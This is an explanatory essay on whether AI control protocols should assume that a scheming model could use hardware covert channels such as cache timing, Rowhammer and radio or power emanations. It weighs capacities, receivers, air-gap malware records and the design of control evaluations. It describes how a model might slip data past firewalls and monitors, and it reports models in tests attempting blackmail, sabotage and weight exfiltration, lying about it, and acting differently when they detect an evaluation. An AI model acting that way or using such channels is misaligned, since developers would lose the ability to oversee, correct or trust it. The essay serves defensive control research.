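# Should AI control protocols assume that a scheming model could use hardware covert channels?

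## What a covert channel is, and why the question arises for AI models

Suppose an AI company lets a language model write software and run it on one of the company's servers. A firewall blocks every connection the model's programs try to open, so they cannot reach the internet, and staff check the files the model returns. But the model's programs still share a processor, memory and a power supply with other programs. The model's programs can vary their workload to slow the others down, warm the chip, or change the radio noise the machine emits. If another program, or a device in the next room, detects these changes and decodes them as ones and zeros, data has left the server without passing through the firewall.

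A covert channel is a way for a cooperating sender and receiver to pass information through something that nobody meant for communication. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the early 1970s, mostly with spies and malicious software in mind. The question arises again for AI models because some researchers now plan for a scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model might try to exfiltrate its weights, which means moving them out of the system without permission. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. A scheming model might also try to coordinate with other running copies of itself. Safeguard designers have to decide whether to assume that it could do either of these things through the hardware.

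### The confinement problem

The idea goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who runs somebody else's program (the "service") on private data. The service may leak the data to its owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of it, whereas a service that does its job badly at least leaves wrong answers as evidence. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the customer. The problem is much the same when the customer is an AI company and the service is an untrusted model.

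Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as a service that writes the data to a file the service's owner can open. Less obviously, a service could encode a few bits in the bill for its work, or vary how heavily it uses the disk so that a program running at the same time can detect changes in the machine's speed. Lampson sorted the leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all".

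Later writers widened the term. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer counted storage channels as covert too. In its current glossary entry, *covert channel*, the US standards agency NIST limits the term to channels inside one system that let "two cooperating entities" break the security policy without exceeding their access rights. But researchers who work on radio and acoustic leaks also use the term for signals that leave the machine.

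Lampson's separate category of legitimate channels is still useful for distinguishing a related problem. A model that hides a message in the wording of a report it is allowed to send is misusing a legitimate channel. The company can inspect or rewrite that report without knowing anything about processors. Hardware covert channels would remain even if the company did this perfectly.

Lampson considered it impractical to isolate a program completely by forbidding it to call any other program. Even routine operating system services, such as reading a disk or sharing processor time, can carry a signal. The alternative was for the operating system to find every channel and make the program's effect on each one match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a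 system of even moderate complexity, and expected enforcement to take substantial resources. If the customer could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding option of limiting each channel's capacity, which is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information reliably.

### Covert channels and side channels

A side channel is a leak from a victim that is not trying to send anything. For example, if an encryption program's running time depends on its secret key, anybody who can time the program learns something about the key. *BETA* (2024), a paper on finding timing leaks in processors, also distinguishes covert channels from side channels by intent. The sender in a covert channel leaks data on purpose, while the "sender" in a side channel is a trusted program that leaks data inadvertently. Usage varies, though. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted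 Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, examines how inspectors might stop the owner of a data centre from smuggling data past their monitors. It uses "side channels" for deliberate transmissions, which this report calls covert channels.

The difference between side channels and covert channels affects who can defend against them. A developer whose encryption program leaks its key through timing wants to fix it, and can often rewrite the program so that its timing no longer depends on the key. A covert sender can't be expected to do the same, so the defence falls to whoever runs the machine. *A Scheduling-Aware Defense Against Prefetching-Based Side-Channel Attacks* (2024) leaves covert channels out of its scope because a typical covert channel has no victim process with an incentive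 to defend against it.

The same paper points out that a covert channel can carry only information the sender already has. This restricts an AI model, because the code it writes often runs on a different machine from the one that holds its weights. If that code cannot read the weights, it cannot send them over any covert channel, however fast.

### Sender, medium and receiver

Every covert channel needs a sender, a shared medium that the sender can alter, and a receiver that can recognize the signal. Kemmerer turned these requirements into a checklist: both processes can reach some attribute of a resource they share, and the sender can alter that attribute in a way the receiver will notice. The two processes also need a way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order. If the signal is how long something takes, both also need a clock. Kemmerer added that a channel matters only where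 the rules forbid the two processes from communicating directly.

A defender can target any item on the list. Preventing co-residency, which means two workloads running on the same physical machine or chip, removes the shared processor. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, removes the ordinary medium but leaves physical ones such as radio and sound.

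A covert channel needs a receiver, and a model that starts to scheme on its own has none by default. In Lampson's example, the receiver is the owner of the service, who wrote the program and is waiting for the data. For a channel inside a computer, another instance of the model or some other cooperating program would have to be running on the same hardware and monitoring the signal as it was sent. For a radio or acoustic channel, somebody would need to have equipment within range or to have taken over a device already there. People who disagree about whether hardware channels matter for AI safety partly disagree about how often such a receiver would be present.

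### How much a channel can carry

Around 1976, Tom Van Vleck, who worked on an early time-sharing system called Multics, told his colleague Bob Mullen that timing channels were unimportant because they were slow, noisy and easily clogged. Mullen came back a few days later with a demonstration. Van Vleck (1990) recalled in *Timing Channels* that a phrase typed into one process came out of another a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a missing letter. The sender affected which pages of a file were already in memory, and the receiver timed how long they took to read. The demonstration ran on a large shared machine at MIT under average load.

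This anecdote is a good reason not to dismiss a channel just because it is noisy. But it is only one anecdote about one machine, and neither man calculated the rate, which Van Vleck loosely described as "teletype speed". He concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

Mullen had appealed to information theory, and the relevant result is the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

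C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency range the signal can occupy. S is the average power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise in the same frequency range. Log2 is the logarithm to base 2, the power to which 2 is raised to get the number in brackets.

A channel with a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal three times as strong as the noise can carry up to C = 1,000 × log2(4) = 2,000 bits per second. If the noise grows until the signal has only a hundredth of the noise's power, C = 1,000 × log2(1.01), or about 14 bits per second. The added noise cuts the rate by a factor of about 140, so it is not quite right to call noise "irrelevant", as Mullen does in Van Vleck's account. But the rate stays above zero, and Lampson had already observed that a suitable encoding gets information through reliably however small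 the sender's effect is, provided there is some effect.

Defenders can also use the formula to calculate an upper limit on how fast a channel can carry data. MIRI reasons that shielding lowers the signal power S, jamming raises the noise N, and no sender can exceed the resulting capacity C, however clever it is. This approach is attractive for AI models because defenders don't have to guess how capable the model is. But the limit is only as good as their figures for B, S and N, and they need to calculate one for every channel that exists.

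The formula describes a continuous signal in random noise, so it suits radio and sound. Channels inside a processor deliver a stream of bits, some of them wrong. For these, *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) computes capacity as the raw bit rate multiplied by 1 − H(e), where e is the probability that a bit arrives wrong and H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e) measures the uncertainty those errors leave. At 1,000 raw bits per second with one bit in five wrong, H(e) is about 0.72 and the capacity is about 278 bits per second. If half the bits are wrong, the received bits are no better than random guesses, so the capacity is zero.

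Interpreting headline rates in the literature therefore takes some care. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, surveyed 83 papers on such attacks and warned against comparing raw rates with error-corrected ones, or laboratory results with results from a working cloud.

### The four routes at issue

Four hardware effects come up most often in this connection.

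- Processors keep copies of recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory that programs on the same chip often share. A sender can change what the cache holds, and a receiver can tell because some data then takes longer to arrive.
- Timing channels in general convey information by when something happens rather than what happens, as Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, puts it. Cache channels are a common example, according to *Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication* (2025), but programs can also delay one another by competing for memory or for a turn on the processor.
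- Rowhammer is a memory fault in which heavy access to one row of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. A program can thereby alter data that it has no permission to write.
- Emanations are the radio, magnetic, acoustic, electrical or thermal energy that equipment gives off while working. Software can influence them by changing what the equipment does, and a suitable receiver nearby may detect the difference even across an air gap.

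Unlike the other examples, Rowhammer is a fault and not by itself a channel. It corrupts memory, which may break a protection, but it does not supply a receiver or a message. Its link to covert channels can be indirect. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* found that some defences against Rowhammer create a timing channel by introducing delays that two cooperating programs on the same machine can observe.

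### What a model might want to send

Whether a given channel is fast enough depends on the message, and the messages that worry people differ enormously in size.

The weights are the largest thing a model might send through a covert channel. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and MIRI calculates that sending it at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years. At the same precision, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

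A secret such as a cryptographic key may be only 256 bits long, but leaking it can still do great damage because whoever receives it may be able to use it over an ordinary network connection.

The smallest message is a signal to another instance. A few bits could be enough to tell it to begin something or hold off. A channel far too slow for sending the weights could easily carry such a signal, so the claim that hardware channels are "too slow" is incomplete without specifying the message.

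### Control protocols and the choice of assumption

A control protocol is a set of safeguards meant to keep a deployment safe even if the model is scheming. It might restrict what the model can reach, monitor what it does, and send doubtful actions to a person for review. Developers want protection that does not depend on the model's good behaviour, partly because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reported that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit.

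Developers test a control protocol by running a control evaluation, which checks whether the protocol holds against a model that they assume is working against it. The result depends on what they allow that model to do. If it may use only files, network requests and written answers, a pass is no evidence that the protocol would stop a model from sending information through caches or radio. If it may use any physical effect, the designers would again need Lampson's total isolation, and perhaps no useful deployment would pass.

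Kemmerer's advice to system designers was to estimate how many bits per second a channel could carry and then decide whether to block it, add noise to slow it, or ignore it. The three answers for AI models run roughly parallel:

1. Designers should assume that a scheming model could use hardware covert channels, and should trust a control protocol only if it closes those channels or stays safe with them open.
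2. Designers should leave hardware channels out of control protocols and evaluations, and spend the effort on easier routes such as network access, stolen credentials and messages hidden in permitted output.
3. Designers should assume that some slow channel will always remain, and should limit what it can carry. They would keep small, valuable secrets out of the model's reach, and protect the weights with measures such as a bandwidth limit, which is a cap, enforced outside the model's reach, on how much data can leave a system in a given time.

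## The case for assuming that a model could use hardware channels

Designers who take this view assume that a scheming model could use any physical effect a program can have on its machine as a covert channel, until they have blocked that channel or shown that it cannot carry anything important. They need not believe that any current model would try. They think that anyone who wants to exclude a channel from consideration should bear the burden of proof.

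In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) apply this thinking to processors. They propose a hypervisor, the layer that isolates a guest program from the machine it runs on, and treat the AI model itself as the attacker. An ordinary processor's access modes control which data a guest can officially read. But the guest and hypervisor leave traces in the same caches and other internal structures, and the guest can learn about the hypervisor from those traces. *Guillotine* calls these leaks "unacceptable" and would give the model processor cores and memory that the hypervisor never runs on. The authors worry mainly about information leaking to the model, which could use it to plan an escape. They would also let the hypervisor clear a core's internal state, in case the model hides information there to pass to itself through a covert channel.

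### The idea in writing on AI confinement

The philosopher David Chalmers raised the idea of a "leakproof" singularity, in which machine intelligence would grow far beyond the human level without affecting the outside world. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) restated this as the AI confinement problem, echoing Lampson's term, and proposed a protocol that might delay harm from the AI while people benefited from it.

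According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI in a sealed container could still make radio waves by moving electrons inside its processors, and could use them to manipulate other devices. A Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio signals, might stop this.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, turned such worries into requirements for containing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They expected careful teams to test an AGI before using it, and wanted a container that would keep it from communicating through radio interference and stop separate tests on shared hardware from signalling to one another. They noted that shielding against emissions exists, but that its users are mainly military.

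A year later, the same three researchers were more guarded in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017). They attributed the idea of turning ordinary components into radios to "futurists" and conceded that it "may seem unlikely". They considered software flaws more pressing because every major sandboxing product they examined had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They also observed that earlier work generally assumed a superintelligent AI that could use any exploit that seemed theoretically possible. That assumption automatically covers hardware channels, but control protocols deal with weaker models, for which including these channels needs a separate argument.

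### Access rules and physical side effects

Designers write access rules for the communication they have in mind, specifying which files a program may open, which network addresses it may contact, and which other programs it may message. A program that warms the processor by running a heavy load breaks none of these rules. Designers could add a rule for each physical effect, but they would need a complete list of these effects, which Lampson doubted anyone could compile.

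Babcock and colleagues gave an example that a designer could easily miss. An AI might adjust its computation to shape a graph of the machine's power use, and so send a message to a researcher or a distant third party who looks at the graph. They presumed there were other such routes that nobody had thought of yet.

Recent designs also leave some covert channels open. *Airlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that puts an AI agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, with the processor enforcing the boundary. The design aims to keep the supervisor's rules and logs intact even after the agent has taken over both its sandbox and the operating system underneath. But the guarantee does not "eliminate all timing and covert channels". Supporters of the assumption can fairly cite this as evidence that strong isolation does not necessarily close covert channels. The researchers, however, knew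 about these channels and still decided that the sandbox was worth building without closing them.

### The evolved radio

The standard example of an unlisted physical effect comes from *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). The paper describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, without the capacitors that normally set its timing. A genetic algorithm designed the circuits by generating candidates, scoring each one, and building the next generation from the best scorers. The candidates were physical circuits, made by setting programmable switches between ten transistors on a board.

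The target frequency was 25 kilohertz. For outputs above 60 hertz, the score was:

fitness = a + k × (fmin/fmax) × (ftarget − |ftarget − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f its average frequency over 20 samples, fmin and fmax are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. The ratio fmin/fmax rewarded a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewarded closeness to the target. At 60 hertz or below, the score was just a. This term rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, because Layzell had found in preliminary trials that transistor networks were extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance.

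Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well because they amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, and those signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond sampling period. An oscilloscope showed that these circuits were not oscillating stably. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, which nobody had planned.

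In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as an electrical path to ground. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of search can exploit any physical property that affects a circuit's behaviour. They also argued that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its writer must specify in advance how the device and its surroundings can interact. A control evaluation that gives the model a fixed list of possible routes has the same limitation.

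The radio is now a stock example of specification gaming, in which an optimizer meets its stated goal in a way that nobody wanted. It appears in a list by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna that Boing Boing excerpted. In another entry, which is closer to ordinary computing, a genetic algorithm that was supposed to classify images instead evolved a timing attack that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive.

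However, the experiment is weaker evidence about scheming models than its fame suggests. The circuit only received signals, which the PCs emitted incidentally, so it exploited something closer to a side channel than a covert channel. The genetic algorithm could also rewire the hardware, whereas a language model usually controls only the software that runs on it. The most important difference is that the algorithm tried many candidates and got a score for each. The circuits it produced were also fragile. In a typical oscillator, swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%, and Bird and Layzell admit that such circuits "do not always generalise well".

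### Later and stronger models

A company may test a control protocol on one model and use it months later on a stronger one. If the evaluation left out hardware channels because the first model could not use them, the result no longer holds once the stronger model can. The company may not notice, since the protocol has not changed. *The AGI Containment Problem* therefore calls for a container that would hold against an AGI smarter than its designers anticipated.

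MIRI (2014), an essay on safety engineering for AGI, used covert channels as a precedent for this sort of preparation because researchers had studied them successfully "decades in advance of being seen in the wild". The precedent supports early research, which is inexpensive. It less clearly supports early defences, since ordinary computer users lost little by not having any for most of those decades.

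A company could instead repeat the evaluation for each new model and start accounting for hardware channels when a model becomes able to use them. This is reasonable for safeguards that engineers can change in a week, but it works less well for processors, buildings and shielding, which take years to replace. Babcock and colleagues similarly argued that some software security improvements need long lead times because they involve more than fixing bugs. Repeated testing also depends on the model showing what it can do, which a scheming model might have reasons to hide.

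### The unequal costs of error

Designers waste some money and convenience if they guard against a channel that no model would ever have used, but the company may lose the weights for good if they leave out one that a model does use. Babcock and colleagues wrote that many of the predicted scenarios "do not allow second chances", and that working containment matters more than fast containment or support for the best development tools.

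The reasoning is easy to write down. Let L be the loss if a model succeeds through the channel, p the probability that it does so if the channel stays open, and c the cost of closing it. Closing the channel is worthwhile if

p × L > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that losing the weights would cost $10 billion and closing the channel would cost $1 million. Closing the channel would then be worthwhile if it prevented a more than one in 10,000 chance of losing the weights, so a designer could have good reason to prevent the attack even if they thought it very unlikely.

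But the formula needs a value for p, and knowing that one error is worse than the other does not provide it. If designers respond to a large L by closing every channel whose p they cannot show to be zero, they end up isolating the model completely. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete is "safe, but useless". They add that AI companies have instead connected their models to the internet and let them run arbitrary code.

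The cost c also includes more than money. Babcock and colleagues warned that researchers might tolerate an awkward container only up to a point, then break something critical to its security to get around a limitation. They described three levels of containment: light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes, medium containment adds modest costs, and heavy containment is meant to hold against a superintelligence. They expected that anyone who adopted heavy containment in a competitive race would fall behind. An overly broad rule can therefore make a system less safe, either because staff work around it or because a less careful company gets ahead.

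The argument from unequal costs is strongest when c is small. It is a good reason to keep two untrusted workloads off the same chip if a spare machine is available, but a much weaker reason to rebuild a data centre to stop a radio signal that has no known receiver.

### The model as an insider

High-security organizations already plan for people who misuse their legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat AI models the same way. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and wrote the memorandum with the AI Policy Network.

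Pistillo and colleagues say an insider risk exists when somebody with authorized access to information, networks or other critical resources takes actions that can damage national security, whether deliberately or by mistake. Models now have such access, since the US Department of War runs them on classified networks. In tests, models have also attempted blackmail, sabotage and the exfiltration of their own weights, and have lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues therefore call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one that human staff pose. They suggest that the risk from models may even be higher, because programmes to detect human insiders are already running, while most existing policies define an insider as a "person" or "personnel" and so may not cover models.

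They recommend three extensions of existing practice:

- adversarial tests of each model in the setting where it will work
- continuous monitoring that reports and blocks misaligned actions
- control measures that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring

They also caution that misbehaviour in an artificial test does not necessarily mean that a model will behave the same way in deployment.

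The memorandum does not mention emanations or any other hardware channel, so supporters of the hardware view have to add that step themselves. They can argue that sites that handle secrets already restrict radio and electrical emanations, and that a model is an insider running on the equipment that produces them. It would be odd, on this argument, for a site to guard against an enemy who might be listening but assume that a hostile program inside would never transmit.

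This extension is reasonable for a site that already has the shielding, because the extra cost is low. The analogy is weaker for an ordinary commercial data centre. Emanation rules exist mainly to stop outsiders from picking up signals that equipment leaks by accident. The human insiders whom the memorandum describes used much simpler methods, such as sending files to news outlets or keeping documents and storage devices at home. A model cannot carry a drive out of the building, so it might turn to hardware channels, but it would probably look for a network connection first.

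One can also accept the insider premise without assuming that the model could use hardware channels. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox for AI coding agents on Apple computers, treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, and calls the reason for its hostility "immaterial". It sets out to defend two boundaries, the host computer and the network.

### Rates, receivers and published attacks

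All four arguments support the claim that a model might use a hardware channel. None of them includes the channel's data rate, so designers cannot tell which messages it could carry.

They also don't supply a receiver. In the channel that Mickens and colleagues describe, the model receives its own message, so it doesn't need an accomplice, but the information stays inside the machine.

Supporters have a good reply to a further difficulty, the lack of feedback. A genetic algorithm starts with no knowledge of radio and has to discover it by trial and error, whereas a language model can start from published research, which describes many hardware attacks in detail. Designers cannot assume that a model lacks this knowledge, because companies now train language models on enormous collections of public text and often let them search the web. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues still thought that developers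 could keep cybersecurity books and hardware manuals away from an AI, because researchers controlled everything it learned from.

Carrying out an attack on an unfamiliar machine is harder than reading about it, because the noise, the hardware and the other workloads may all differ from those in the paper. A model usually has to try things and measure the results. Babcock and colleagues noted that an AI able to run experiments might work out its environment for itself. A model that runs code at both ends of a channel inside one computer can experiment in this way, because it can compare what it sent with what arrived. It cannot do this with a radio receiver in the next building unless somebody there has a way to reply.

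## The case for leaving hardware channels out

Designers who take this view accept that hardware covert channels exist, but would still build control protocols and evaluations around the routes a model is most likely to use. They would state that caches, memory faults and radio are out of scope, and leave those to whoever runs the machines and the building.

The nearest published advice concerns ordinary computer security. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the malware that spies had built to cross air gaps. It urged defenders to block the techniques attackers had actually used "before starting to look into the many theoretical air gap bypass techniques". ESET had government and industrial networks in mind, but most of its reasoning also applies to AI models.

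### The easiest route

An adversary that needs only one way out will usually take the one most likely to work. A model may find a flaw in its sandbox, and Babcock and colleagues found recent critical vulnerabilities in every major sandboxing product they examined. A model that writes reports already has a channel to the people who read them. If it can talk to staff, it might persuade one of them to copy a file or grant it access. To use a hardware channel, by contrast, it would have to understand an unfamiliar machine, overcome the noise and find a receiver.

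Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of getting data out through a software flaw and a 0.1% chance of doing so through a hardware channel, and that the two chances are independent. The chance that at least one route works is

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.001) = 0.1009

or 10.09%. Closing the hardware channel completely would bring this down to 10%. Merely halving the chance of a software escape would bring it down to about 5.1%. A team with limited time should therefore work on the software.

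This conclusion depends on hardware channels being much less likely to succeed, and the best evidence for that comes from the behaviour of human spies.

### What spies have used to cross air gaps

An air gap closes the most obvious route, the network, so malware designed to cross one shows what determined attackers try next. ESET compared all 17 frameworks of this kind (sets of malicious programs that work together) then publicly known, which spanned about 15 years. All 17 were for espionage, and ESET attributed them all to advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced attackers, typically with state backing.

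Every malware framework ESET examined used USB drives to carry data across the air gap. ESET found no case of "actual or suspected use of covert physical transmission", its term for sending data by radio, sound and similar means. It would have included malware that used radio, because its definition covered any covert, offline means of communication between the isolated system and the attacker.

Most of the frameworks started from an ordinary computer with internet access. Where ESET knew how that computer was infected, the attackers had used familiar methods such as malicious email attachments and links. The malware then copied itself onto a USB drive, and somebody carried the drive to the isolated network. Some frameworks exploited a flaw in Windows to run automatically, while others tricked a legitimate user into opening a file. A few seem to have relied on a collaborator at the site.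 The attackers crossed the gap by exploiting software flaws and people, as we would expect from the easiest-route argument.

Later attacks on air-gapped systems also relied on removable drives. In 2024, ESET described two sets of tools that a group called GoldenJackal had built within five years to reach such systems, both of which used USB drives. The group used one set against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and the other against a government organization in the European Union between 2022 and 2024. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean group's campaign, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025, that used removable drives to pass commands and stolen data across the gap.

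Researchers keep demonstrating new physical channels. In October, *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reported one that uses USB power signals. But a month later, *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (Hindustan Times, 2026) focused on insiders in its warning about India's air-gapped defence networks.

The one well-known alleged exception is BadBIOS, malware that the security researcher Dragos Ruiu said communicated through speakers and microphones. According to SideChannel's *USB based malware raises suspicions of hostile attacks in air gapped environments*, Ruiu never shared evidence that would have let antivirus companies catalogue it. Two German researchers later showed that such a method could work, but not that anybody had used it.

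The field record is good evidence about spies' preferences, but 17 frameworks are a small sample. None was found to use a physical channel, but even if they were a random sample, the true share that do could be as high as about 16% at the 95% confidence level. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked documents, and ESET never found samples of them.

The preference for USB drives may not carry over to AI. Government offices with air gaps often have staff who carry files back and forth, whereas a model in a commercial data centre may never have access to a USB drive. It is more likely to have a network connection, which is even easier to use.

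### Who would be listening

A hardware covert channel only works if there is a receiver to pick up the signal. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University, one of the most prolific researchers on air-gap channels, describes an attack in which the receiver is a phone or laptop carried by "a malicious insider or visitor". Someone who can bring a receiver that close may well have simpler ways to steal data. For example, an insider with access to the machine could copy the files onto a drive much faster.

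A model that started to scheme on its own would first have to recruit someone to receive the signal, or take over a device within range. Either would require an ordinary channel, which the model could probably use to send the data instead. At most, a hardware channel would help a model with a brief or closely monitored outside connection to keep communicating without it.

*TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) concedes that earlier electromagnetic channels typically needed highly specialized receivers near the victim, "which limits their real-world impact". It presents a channel that ordinary commercial receivers can pick up. LoRa is a long-range radio technology for low-power devices, and people have already installed many LoRa receivers for other purposes, so a suitable one is more likely to be nearby. However, the attacker still needs access to what the receiver picks up, through either an accomplice or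 a compromised device.

The receiver argument has two weak spots. An outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights, might install a receiver without the model asking for one, though the model would still have to know or guess that somebody was listening, and how. The argument also does little to rule out channels inside a computer. A company may run many instances of one model on the same hardware, and any of them could act as the receiver for another.

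### What an evaluation can measure

Suppose a company compares two control protocols. The first leaves a network connection open, and the second blocks it and checks every file that leaves the sandbox. If the evaluation assumes the model can use every physically possible channel, both protocols fail, because the model's code can still change the machine's temperature and radio noise under either one. The results don't show the company which protocol is safer, even though the second obviously is.

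Evaluators can compare imperfect safeguards by how much effort it takes to defeat them. Two researchers at Chalmers University tried this by asking students to break into a computer system and recording their successes. According to the *Conference Report* on a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, the break-in times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours. Evaluators can compare such figures across systems only if the attackers have to do the work. If the rules grant them a successful attack, the effort is zero for every system.

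An evaluation needs explicit limits on what the attacker can do. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, a 2026 audit of methods for generating encryption keys, examined 24 security claims and found none fully supported, often because nobody had specified an attacker.

A result obtained under such limits can still mislead people who forget them. When NIST was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, the designers of one candidate, DFC, had proved that it resisted certain attacks under a mathematical model. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* noted that other researchers had found attacks outside the model that worked against reduced versions of DFC. The designers replied that their proof still provided additional security, but agreed that provable security was "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". Similarly, a pass on a control evaluation that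 leaves out hardware applies only to the routes the evaluation tested.

This is a strong argument against assuming that the model can use any physically possible channel. It doesn't justify leaving hardware out altogether, since an evaluator could include a specific channel and require the attacking team to make it work on the company's own machines. That test could distinguish good protection from bad, but it would take specialist skills and equipment, and supporters of leaving hardware out would rather spend that effort on software.

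### Leaving it to facility security

Radio waves leave a building in the same way whether a scheming model, a spy's malware or an innocent program produced them. The people responsible for the facility can therefore reduce the leak without knowing whether the model is scheming. They also control the most important factors, such as the walls, the cabling and who may bring a phone inside, while a control researcher typically controls none of them.

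Governments have handled emanations like this for decades, under the name TEMPEST. The US Congressional Research Service lists four main countermeasures. The first is distance, since a safe zone of many hundreds of feet makes the signal harder for a sensor to detect. Shielding can also help. *ODINI* (2018) acknowledges that shielding makes most air-gap covert channels ineffective, although it presents a magnetic channel that gets through. Facility security can therefore greatly reduce the problem but can't guarantee a complete solution.

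The history of TEMPEST also shows that a blanket assumption can be expensive. In the Department of Defense's *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry* (1984), an under secretary complained that precautions at contractors often far exceeded national policy and imposed "unwarranted costs". GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), an audit for Congress, reported that the department spent an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars a year on TEMPEST, and that the armed services sometimes bought protection without determining whether they needed it.

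GAO also found that the services and their contractors sometimes made the opposite mistake and processed classified information without evaluating the emanation risk at all. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake if its control team assumed the facility team was handling hardware channels and the facility team had never heard of them. Channels between programs on one chip are especially likely to be missed, because shielding a building doesn't block them. Leaving hardware channels out of the control protocol is reasonable only if someone else has agreed to handle them.

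### When the easy routes are closed

The easiest-route argument gets weaker as the other safeguards improve. If the company in the earlier example reduces the chance of a software escape from 10% to 0.05%, the hardware channel, still at 0.1%, accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk. A model with no other way out would also have more reason to work on the hardware, so the 0.1% might rise.

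Attackers do keep going when an easier route is closed. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the study of the 17 frameworks, said in an ESET press release (2021) that as air-gapping spreads, attackers are "equally honing their skills". ESET considers that attacking an air-gapped network takes many more resources than attacking one on the internet, yet GoldenJackal attacked such networks twice.

Supporters of leaving hardware out can answer that GoldenJackal still didn't use radio. It moved to the next easiest route, a USB drive that someone carried. In practice, a defender rarely closes every route except the hardest one, so hardware channels can wait until the easier routes are under control.

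This is a good answer for a company whose models have internet access, but not for one that has already removed network access, restricted removable drives and checked all output. All 17 frameworks could use a USB drive, so they cannot show what attackers do when USB drives are unavailable too. The exclusion should be temporary, and the company should decide in advance what would end it. Otherwise its most secure deployments, where a breach would probably do the most damage, will rely on an argument that no longer applies to them.

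### Attacks that leave no trace

Spies may use emanations regularly without anyone noticing. *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, describes how an officer at a small US cryptographic centre in Japan was routinely inspecting the surrounding area in 1962 when he saw a carefully concealed antenna under the eaves of a hospital across the street. Nothing inside the centre had revealed it. The Congressional Research Service confirms that intelligence services went on to use emanation attacks, so the absence of such attacks from a list of malware doesn't prove that they don't happen.

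However, an antenna of this kind exploits a side channel, so there is no malware to find. A covert channel needs a sending program, and investigators who recover that program can examine how it was built to communicate, even if nobody recorded the transmission. ESET's failure to find any such malware is therefore stronger evidence against the use of covert channels than against passive listening.

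The record of known attacks on air-gapped machines is probably biased towards USB drives, because malware that used other channels may have gone undetected, though nobody can say how large the bias is. ESET relies on reports from computers that run its products, and air-gapped machines don't send any. Several of the known malware frameworks went undetected for years. Most of them also relied on a connected computer, where a security company had a chance to spot them, whereas malware that transmitted by radio could send data out without using one. Even with GoldenJackal, ESET never observed the component that must have copied files from the isolated machine onto the USB drive, and inferred its existence from what it found on the connected side.

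Unlike ESET, an AI company can record all the code its model runs, but it may still fail to recognize a transmission. Kaspersky's *Radio leaks* describes trying to track covert radio signals from a processor as useless because they look too much like the hardware's normal operation. The program that produces them may look just as ordinary, since it only has to vary how hard the processor works.

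## The case for assuming a slow channel and limiting what it can carry

Even if some hardware channel will always stay open, designers can limit how much it carries. On this middle view, they assume that a scheming model has a working covert channel and someone to receive its messages, but that the channel carries no more than a stated number of bits per second. They then ask what harm the model could do at that rate. If the harm could be serious, they lower the limit or remove the model's access to the information it might send.

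Designers who assume a slow channel don't have to estimate how likely a model is to discover one. They can still tell a good control protocol from a bad one by giving the attacking team the same slow channel under both and comparing the damage.

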